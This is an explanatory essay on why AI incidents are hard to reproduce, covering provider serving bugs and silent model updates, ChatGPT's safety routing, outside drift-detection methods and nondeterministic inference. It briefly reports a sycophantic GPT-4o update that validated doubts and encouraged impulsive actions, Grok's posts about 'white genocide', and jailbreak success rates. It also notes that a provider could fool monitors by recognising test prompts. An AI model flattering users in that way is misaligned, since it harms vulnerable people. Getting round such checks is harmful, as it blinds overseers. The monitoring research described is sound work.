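In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that ran the models, which it described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The company serves Claude on three types of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and tries to make the results equivalent on all of them.

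The first bug appeared on 5 August, when a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers intended for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server during the incident.

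A second bug started on 25 August. A faulty setting on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days, and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

The third bug involved the software that picks out the most probable next tokens before sampling one of them. Anthropic used an approximate method for this step to save time. A new version of the sampling code exposed an error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, and the approximate method sometimes dropped the most probable token. A workaround that Anthropic had introduced for a related problem in December 2024 had been hiding this error. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, and the error came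 back in a worse form.

Anthropic confirmed this third bug on Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. Whether the bug appeared depended on apparently irrelevant details, such as which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

Other things made the investigation harder. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so Anthropic's evaluations missed much of the damage. The company's privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look contradictory.

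Users learned about this gradually. On 9 September, Anthropic's status page notice *Model output quality* (2025) reported that a bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests since 5 August, with more impact from 29 August. Anthropic published the 16% figure eight days later. A developer who logged strange answers throughout August would have had no official reason to suspect the servers until September.

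A week after the repairs, a developer could easily have rerun a prompt that had produced one of those strange answers, but the result would probably have been misleading. The same prompt sent to the same snapshot could return a normal answer, because the weights were the same and the servers now worked. The faulty configuration was gone, so the developer would have needed Anthropic's records to know whether the original request had gone through it.

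Testing while the first bug was active would not have been simple either. If a fraction *m* of requests reaches a faulty server, the rate that a tester sees is

*m* × *p*(*c*, *s*_faulty) + (1 − *m*) × *p*(*c*, *s*_healthy).

Suppose, hypothetically, that an error occurs in 20% of answers from faulty servers and never in answers from healthy ones. If 16% of requests are misrouted to faulty servers, the overall error rate is 3.2%, and a tester needs 93 independent requests for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. If only 0.8% are misrouted, the rate falls to 0.16%, and the tester needs almost 1,900 requests for the same chance.

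Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Those figures don't account for this, because they treat each request as having its own chance of reaching a faulty server. A tester who ran a hundred attempts in one session might have sent nearly all of them to a healthy server and wrongly concluded that the error was very rare, or to a faulty server and concluded that it was common.

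At its peak, the routing error affected only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service, and the other two bugs did not affect outside platforms. Investigators who reran a Claude incident through Amazon would have been very unlikely to find the fault, even with the right weights.

### Several changes at once: Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code had quality problems again in March and April 2026. This time Anthropic's API and underlying servers worked normally, and the problems came from the product built on them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, explains three separate changes behind the problems.

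On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Less effort usually means a faster but worse answer. Anthropic explained the change in the product at the time, and users could choose a higher setting, but most kept the default. After complaints, the company reversed the decision on 7 April.

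The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to save money by deleting the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a Claude Code session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code deleted older reasoning again on every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had done things, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

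On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the line on 20 April.

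For someone who used Opus 4.6 with the default settings, the changes combined like this:

- From 4 to 26 March, the model used less reasoning effort.
- From 26 March to 7 April, it used less effort and could also lose its earlier reasoning.
- From 7 to 10 April, effort was back to high, but the bug remained.
- From 10 to 16 April, none of the three problems applied.
- From 16 to 20 April, the new length limits applied.

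InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the symptoms varied greatly depending on when people used the tool and which features they used. Fortune (2026) found that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response, and others had cancelled their subscriptions.

Anthropic itself had difficulty reproducing the faults. Some of its staff were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. An internal experiment with message queues made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public builds. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The case shows a real risk that a safety team will test the wrong configuration in good faith. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the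 same build as customers.

Small effects are hard to detect. If the success rate on a set of programming tasks fell from 70% to 67% after the prompt change, a tester would need about 1,900 runs with each prompt before the gap reached twice its standard error. An individual programmer would have little chance of distinguishing that drop from bad luck.

Even so, outsiders could have rerun more here than in the other cases, because the API had not changed and Anthropic's explanation was unusually specific. A week after it appeared, anyone could set Opus 4.6 to medium effort, use the API setting that deletes old reasoning on every turn, or put the published length limits back into a system prompt. The prompt test would be inexact, because Anthropic said the length limits had caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, which it did not list.

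Before 23 April, users lacked the information to do any of this. For example, a programmer whose session went wrong on 27 March could have rerun it on the faulty version a week later, because the bug was still live. But a fresh session would have worked properly until it had sat idle for more than an hour, and few people would think to include that wait in a test.

In January 2026, OpenAI mistakenly cut GPT-5.2's reasoning time, a similar problem that it explained in less detail. It made a second small reduction to the Standard setting on 3 February, and did not publish the size of either cut. An outsider could therefore have known that two Standard answers from different weeks had received different amounts of reasoning, but could not have recreated the conditions for either one.

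### Routing between models in ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically between several models. VentureBeat reported that the switching system was broken at first and sent some prompts to the wrong model. A user in that first week might reasonably have blamed GPT-5 for a poor answer when a different variant would have given a better one.

OpenAI soon began to use routing for safety as well. On 2 September, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies seemed to come from another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a safety router that worked on each message separately and switched models temporarily (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said ChatGPT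 would identify the active model if the user asked.

OpenAI had announced the general plan in advance but did not automatically tell users when it affected a particular reply. The Decoder reported that users had identified one of the models receiving the rerouted messages as a variant named `gpt-5-chat-safety`. It also noted that the system now covered sensitive or emotional topics in general, whereas OpenAI's earlier description had focused on acute distress.

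OpenAI changed the destination again within days, when it began rolling out a new version of GPT-5 Instant on 3 October with better training for conversations about distress. If the user had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model, such conversations now went to this version instead of a slower reasoning model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. The change presumably helped users, but it replaced both the model and the route that an investigator would have wanted to test.

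Someone who used ChatGPT on 7 October to repeat a troubling GPT-4o conversation from 30 September might have had some messages answered by GPT-4o and others by the new GPT-5 Instant. In the original conversation, the messages that GPT-5 Instant answered in the repeat might have gone to a reasoning model or to the safety variant. Unless the user had asked at the time which model was active, the transcript might not show where the switches happened.

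An investigator could have used the API to study a single harmful reply by keeping the earlier conversation fixed and regenerating the reply with each model that might have written it. If all the candidates behave badly, it matters less which one was responsible. Reconstructing the whole conversation is much harder, because every reply influences the user's next message. With two candidate models and ten replies, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of models, and the API may not offer every model that the router could have used.

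Recent updates have made product names even less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on 6 August that Plus and Pro subscribers would get a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with more reliable facts and more focused answers. The name stayed the same, although 9to5Mac reported that the version in ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for longer tasks and programming, would not change. OpenAI's regular release notes have no entry for that date, so an investigator who checked only those would have missed the update.

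In this case, the split might have helped an investigator. If all three products had used one version before 6 August, the old model was still available in Work and Codex a week later, and could have been compared with the new one, allowing for the different system prompts and tools. The old model would have been available only by chance, and that will not last. OpenAI plans to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chats and from most use in Work and Codex on 23 December 2026, less than six months after its launch, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements.

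On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make it more concise and less flattering. Everyone on the Free and Go plans got the new version, as did people who had not signed in, but Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model that takes over when they reach their GPT-6 message limit. To identify the version behind a flattering answer from early November, an investigator would need to know the user's plan and, for a Plus or Pro subscriber, whether they had reached that limit.

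### Why providers move quickly

OpenAI had a good reason to withdraw the April version of GPT-4o before outsiders could study it. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI was concerned about mental health and emotional over-reliance, especially as more people were using ChatGPT for personal advice. Another week online would have produced more evidence, but it would also have exposed more users to the same behaviour, and some might have made terrible decisions as a result. Similarly, xAI could not reasonably have let Grok keep posting about "white genocide" so that researchers could measure how often it did so.

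A quick repair can leave even the provider unsure what a bug affected. Anthropic rolled back the faulty token-selection code on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had never reproduced the fault on that model. Afterwards, it could say only that the bug had probably affected some Sonnet 4 requests. Accepting that uncertainty seems reasonable, because waiting for proof would have meant more bad answers for customers who were already complaining.

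But the need for speed only justifies ending public access. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o in about a day because it still had a working copy. It could also have kept the withdrawn version offline for investigators without exposing ordinary users to it. OpenAI did not say in its account of the rollback whether it did this.

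## Measuring drift in API models from outside

In the recorded cases, outsiders depended on providers to explain what had changed, and the explanations were late or incomplete. To build an independent record, outsiders have to send a model the same prompts at different times and compare the answers. Researchers have done this since 2023, and their methods have become far cheaper and more sensitive.

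### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many users thought GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks, including mathematics, programming, opinion surveys, medical exam questions and requests that a model should refuse.

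The most widely quoted result came from asking whether a number was prime or composite. On 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's average response shrank from 638 characters to about four, just enough for "[No]". The June version labeled nearly every number composite, so it got about half right.

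The first draft of the study had reported a much larger fall in accuracy, from 97.6% to 2.4%, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated to a wider audience. That draft used 500 numbers, all prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The reported fall came from a change in the model's default answer, not a loss of mathematical ability. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no evidence that GPT-4 had lost a capability. They argued that a model gets its capabilities mainly from its long and expensive initial training, while cheaper fine-tuning can change its behaviour at any time.

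The revised figures weaken this objection. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, its overall score of 84.0% means it also recognised about 70% of the composites, so it was not simply guessing "prime". But the revised test used randomly chosen composites, many of which would have had an obvious factor such as 2 or 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with any factor below 30. The March version could probably spot an easy composite without being able to work through a hard one.

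The programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed all non-code text, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version still solved 52%. So GPT-4 had become better at these problems but worse at following the instruction to return only code.

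A change in behaviour can spoil a rerun even if the model's capabilities are intact. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With a popular jailbreak prompt added, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. An investigator who retried a successful March jailbreak on the June version would often have got a refusal.

Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the change could be chance. The June version of GPT-3.5 answered 27% of the survey questions differently from the March version. When they ran each version twice, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the 27%.

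However, OpenAI had openly dated both versions and offered them side by side. The study shows how far two known versions can differ, but gives no evidence that either one changed secretly. *ChatLog* (2023) came closer to testing for secret changes by testing ChatGPT repeatedly over several months. ChatGPT's score on a reading test fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Results were fairly stable in April and May, then shifted again between June and July. Shifts like these suggest that the model was updated, but don't prove it.

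A later change can be dated more precisely. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models for 18 months on the same task, predicting a material property called the band gap. GPT-4o's performance varied by as much as 43%, mostly because of a change to the endpoint (the API address for the model) on 20 November 2024. GPT-4's varied by 9%. Scores like these are easy to understand, but they require questions with known answers, and a model can change a great deal without getting more of them wrong.

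### Change detection as a hypothesis test

A more general approach compares the answers themselves. Let *P* be the probability distribution of an API's answers to a fixed set of prompts in one period, and *Q* the distribution in a later period. People outside the company can't see either distribution, but they can draw samples from both. They then test whether the samples are compatible with the null hypothesis, *P* = *Q*, or favour the alternative, *P* ≠ *Q*.

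Two samples from an unchanged model will differ a little by chance, so a test computes a *p*-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. The tester picks a threshold in advance, often 5%, and reports a change when the *p*-value falls below it. The threshold sets the rate of false alarms. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real change, which depends on the size of the change and the number of samples.

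Investigators planning a rerun want to confirm that the model has not changed since the incident. A test that finds no change may have had too little statistical power to detect one, so its result is reassuring only if the tester can also say how large a change it would probably have caught.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the problem in this form and compared several tests. The best one counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. It averages this count over pairs of answers within the first sample, pairs within the second, and pairs with one answer from each. The test statistic, an estimate of what statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is

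(average within the first) + (average within the second) − 2 × (average between the two).

If nothing has changed, answers from different periods should be as similar as answers from the same period, and the statistic should be close to zero. Suppose answers from the same period match at 12 positions on average, and answers from different periods match at 9. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To check whether 6 is unusually large, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, recalculate the statistic, and repeat the split many times. The *p*-value is the share of random splits that give 6 or more.

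The researchers tried this on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They compressed some copies and watermarked others, adding a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is encouraging for anyone monitoring a model without knowing what the provider might change.

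"Model Equality Testing" (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports tests, run that summer for less than $1 per audit, of 31 commercial endpoints offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave detectably different answers from the weights Meta had published. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses his connection to the company and reports that no provider saw the results before publication.

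*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) evaluated the method less favourably, finding that its power to detect compressed copies of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, that is about as good as reporting a change at random one time in twenty. The method also needs a trusted reference. Meta's published weights provided one for Llama, but for a closed model such as GPT-4o, an outsider's only reference may be answers collected earlier from the same API.

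### Logprob tracking

Comparing whole answers is expensive and wastes information. When an API returns only the word "The", the user can see which token the software picked, but not whether the model gave it a probability of 40% or 90%. Some APIs also return log probabilities, or logprobs, which are the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. In their December 2025 paper on logprob tracking, Chauvin and colleagues used logprobs to monitor APIs with the single-letter prompt "x".

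The method has five steps:

1. Send "x" to the API and request one token of output, with the logprobs of the likeliest tokens. Depending on the provider, the API returns between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat the request several times in each of two periods.
3. For each token, average its logprob in each period. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest logprob in that response, since the missing value cannot have been higher.
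4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all *n* tokens seen.
5. Mix the responses from both periods, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large.

If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the average logprobs of token *i* in the first and second periods, step 4 gives the test statistic

*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|.

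In an invented example with two tokens, suppose the averages move from −0.50 and −1.20 to −0.62 and −1.00. Then *S* = (0.12 + 0.20)/2 = 0.16. If 3 of 1,000 random splits produce a value of 0.16 or more, the *p*-value is 0.003, and the tester would report a change.

Logprobs fluctuate slightly between identical requests, partly because of what else the server is processing, so they have to be averaged. One token is usually enough because most ways of modifying a model, such as fine-tuning or compression, affect nearly all of its weights. For example, training a model on medical questions will probably also slightly change its response to a meaningless "x".

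The researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change logprob tracking could detect. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights and made 58 altered versions of each. They fine-tuned some for 1 to 512 steps, removed weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They then compared logprob tracking with Model Equality Testing and a simpler method that tracks accuracy on 100 algebra questions.

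| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a pair of models that differ than to a pair that do not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

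Logprob tracking was clearly the cheapest of the three methods. It also scored higher on accuracy than the algebra questions, but that lead is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. It was much better than both rivals at detecting some small changes. For example, it reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while Model Equality Testing needed about half the weights to be removed. All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that alters the weights much less.

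TinyChange includes only changes to weights, not the new system prompts, different routers or stricter filters that caused several of the recorded incidents. A new system prompt would normally shift the next-token probabilities too, so logprob tracking should often detect one, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often.

### Four months of monitoring

A year of hourly samples costs less than a postage stamp, so Chauvin and colleagues were able to sample 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They collected over 1.7 million responses and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints belonging to seven providers.

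They had no list of real changes to check against, so they used a deliberately strict rule. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before. They flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and also at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The second condition protects against false alarms on endpoints that are always noisy.

This rule was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. It required an *average* logprob difference of 1.0, and a difference of that size means the probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The invented example above, with *S* = 0.16, would have been far below the threshold. The 37 cases therefore probably undercount the changes, although without confirmation from the providers, some could be false alarms. Two seem to be duplicates, because the same change appeared on the free and paid versions of an endpoint.

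Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The company hosting an open-weight model can alter how it runs the model or replace it, even though the published weights never change. Most of the endpoints in the study served open-weight models, but that explains only part of the imbalance. The 34 changes all occurred at the seven providers other than OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, over a combined 31.5 years of observation, or roughly one per endpoint per year. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three changes in 11.3 years, or about one per endpoint every four years.

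The researchers found no suspected changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is good evidence that OpenAI's API models were not undergoing large shifts every few weeks. But they observed those endpoints for a combined total of only 6.9 years. If large changes happen at random, finding none in that time is compatible with a true rate as high as one per endpoint every 2.3 years. Smaller changes could have been more common. The researchers also flagged a change in Azure's copy of GPT-4o, so an investigator should not assume that a model behaves the same way at every company that offers it.

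One of OpenAI's stable endpoints was `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) tested the same snapshot from August to October 2025, asking it one physics problem ten times every three hours, and reported daily and weekly cycles in its performance. Both results can be right. Each window of 24 hourly samples covers a whole day, so a daily cycle largely cancels out, and a modest weekly cycle would not cross the strict threshold. But anyone who compares results from a Monday morning with results from a Saturday night might mistake a regular cycle for an update.

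In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some of the providers about changes they had suspected. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of these answers showed whether a particular alarm was correct.

### APIs that return only text

Logprob tracking works on a minority of APIs. The researchers could reach 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, and only 164 of them returned logprobs. The ten providers in their field study did not include Anthropic or Google.

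In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) got similar sensitivity from text alone. They look for prompts, which they call border inputs, where two first tokens are almost equally likely. They set the temperature as low as possible, which normally makes the software pick the most likely token every time. When two tokens are nearly tied, it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

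This works because a low temperature magnifies small differences between tokens' scores. The model gives each token a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Suppose two tokens both score 5.00, so that each has a 50% chance, and an update lowers one of them to 4.95. At a temperature of 1, the chances become about 51% and 49%, and a tester would need thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, the gap of 0.05 becomes 5, the chances become 99.3% and 0.7%, and a handful of samples would usually be enough. The paper proves more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become almost impossible to detect on an ordinary prompt and extremely easy to detect on a border input.

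To find border inputs, the tester sends many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. On an extended version of TinyChange, testing with five such prompts and three samples of each reached an AUC of 0.90 and cost about $2.20 a year. At the same price, the best existing text-only method, a low-temperature form of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.61.

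The researchers found border inputs on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. A developer who had not read the changelog would have kept using the old name.

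This method may be hardest to use on the models that matter most in incidents. Chauvin and colleagues left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, which excludes most flagship models. The method also works best when the tester can set the temperature close to zero, but OpenAI now tells developers to remove that setting from requests to GPT-6 Astra. The method failed on two Amazon endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first token the model produced.

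Other text-only detectors cost more to run but depend on fewer conditions. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then compared features such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary. Four of the five OpenAI models in the study had disappeared from the API by January 2024, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the full comparison.

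*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares them with an earlier batch. The system accumulates evidence across batches, which helps it detect small changes. In controlled tests, it detected switches to a new model, a compressed copy and different serving software at the first opportunity, but needed 18 batches to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6.

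In November 2025, the same system compared companies offering Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes, while DeepInfra's triggered an alarm on nearly every batch. A provider that spreads requests across different kinds of hardware can look permanently unstable, so the alarms don't show that DeepInfra was updating the model several times a day. Real updates on such an endpoint are hard to tell from the usual noise.

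*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang et al., 2026) describes another inexpensive test, for customers of relays, which resell access to other companies' models and have an incentive to substitute cheaper ones. The customer asks the model to choose at random from a list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and which options they favour differs from model to model. An audit uses five such questions and 250 requests in total, costs between $0.003 and $0.048, and usually detects when one of 16 current models has been substituted for another.

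Miao and colleagues can also estimate which model a relay has substituted by finding the closest match among fingerprints they recorded earlier. This could help in investigating incidents, because somebody who had stored fingerprints of several snapshots could check which one an endpoint was serving on a given day, even after the provider had retired the others. The method would not identify the version behind a single worrying transcript, because it needs hundreds of answers to its own questions, collected at the time.

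### Using a change record in an investigation

Suppose a chatbot built on an API model gives dangerous advice on 3 March, and a detector flags a change on that API on 10 March. An investigator who reran the conversation on 12 March has good reason not to treat the result as a test of the original model. The investigator can also cite dated evidence if the provider insists that nothing changed. The detector therefore gives the investigator more information than the model's name alone.

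The investigator could not tell from the alarm what had changed. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues flagged the endpoint of a company called Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The weights may have stayed the same. In one alarm in the logprob study, the text of the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. Miao and colleagues state that a test based on answers alone cannot distinguish a new model from a hidden system prompt, an added search tool or other changes in the serving stack. Cryptographic proofs of which model ran would be more specific, but they need the provider's cooperation.

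An alarm also doesn't show that the change matters to the incident. The most sensitive detectors respond to a single step of fine-tuning, which might have no practical effect on how a model handles a suicidal user. The size of a change is only a rough guide to its effects. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Harmful behaviour may be even harder to predict from statistical distance, since it often appears only in particular kinds of conversation.

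Finding out whether the relevant behaviour changed requires testing that behaviour. Kaplan argues that earlier studies of this kind, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues, did not state how small a change they could have detected. He proposes treating such a test like a laboratory instrument. The tester first compares a model with itself, which should give a difference of zero, then measures models with known amounts of harmful training. If the test later finds no change, the tester reports how large a change it could have missed. On two small open-weight models, his test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

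An investigator needs that last figure most. Suppose a test would probably catch a three-point change in the behaviour behind an incident, and it finds no change between the incident and the rerun. If the altered prompt then produces the behaviour 25 points less often than the original, an update is unlikely to be the reason, provided that the test questions resemble the incident. The resemblance matters because a combined score can hide changes in particular behaviours. In a preliminary run, Kaplan scored seven kinds of behaviour together, and the overall score did not move even though two of them had clearly shifted.

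All of these methods need measurements from before the incident, so someone must already be monitoring the right API when it happens. Cost matters because this monitoring has to start before there is any particular reason for it. An earlier project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day with ordinary benchmark questions, at $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days. At today's prices, a university or regulator could easily afford to monitor every major API and keep the results, but it would still have to choose its behavioural tests before knowing what the next incident would involve.

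Monitoring can also miss faults that affect only some requests. When Anthropic's routing error was affecting only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a monitor that sent one request an hour would have reached the wrong servers about once every five days, too rarely to noticeably change its averages. A provider could also avoid detection by recognising test prompts, such as the single letter "x", and answering them with the old model. There is no evidence that any provider has done this. However, on 24 September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token monitoring there impossible. OpenAI did not apply the rule to its own API.

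Even perfect monitoring of an API would have missed the Claude Code faults of 2026, which were in the product. API monitoring also reveals little about a consumer app. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the API. GPT-5 behaved more harmfully in the app than through the API, while GPT-4o behaved less harmfully there, so testers cannot apply a standard correction to API results.

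Testing the app directly is slow. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy every message into ChatGPT by hand, for 28 conversations of 20 turns each. They note that outsiders cannot test at scale how OpenAI's router redirects sensitive conversations, because the API does not include the router. To record how the sycophantic GPT-4o update behaved in the app, outsiders would have had to type in test conversations during the few days before OpenAI rolled it back.

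## Why an unchanged model can still give a different result

Even if monitoring finds no change and the provider confirms there was none, an investigator who sends the incident's exact prompt to the same snapshot will probably get a different answer from the one in the transcript. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks tokens partly by chance. The rest comes from the arithmetic on the provider's servers and remains even when a developer turns the deliberate randomness off.

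### Randomness by design

If the model gives token *i* a score of *zᵢ*, the software picks it at temperature *T* with probability

*P*(*i*, *T*) = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

Suppose three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their chances of being picked are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, they are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Software treats a temperature of exactly zero as an instruction to always pick the highest-scoring token.

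The choice of token can be repeatable even at a temperature above zero. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models, computes random-looking noise from a seed and adds it to the scores, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The same scores and seed then always give the same token. But two identical requests often produce slightly different scores.

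### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store these scores with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,230, get 1,234 and round it back to 1,230. Adding another 4 would again change nothing. But if it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238 would round to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an example in which adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

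A graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time, and the usual calculations for producing a token don't depend on which processor finishes first. Horace He therefore argues that a common explanation for varying answers is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, answers vary because chips do many calculations in parallel and add the results in whatever order they finish.

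The batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together, can change from one run to the next. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up long sums according to the size of the batch. With a large batch, each processor core can handle a whole sum by itself. With a small one, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts, which changes the rounding. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was, although it isn't affected by what other users wrote.

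Batch size is the main cause, but there are others. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that a server groups the sums differently when it reads 150 tokens at once than when it reads 100 and generates the other 50. Chauvin and colleagues add that successive requests to an API are likely to reach different chips.

Most rounding differences between runs are too small to change which token scores highest. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

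He tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, by asking it 1,000 times at temperature zero to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". He got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When he switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical.

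The first difference in this experiment was harmless, since Queens is part of New York City. But load can also change the substance of an answer. Xin and colleagues changed only the load on an SGLang server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

### What serving software offers in 2026

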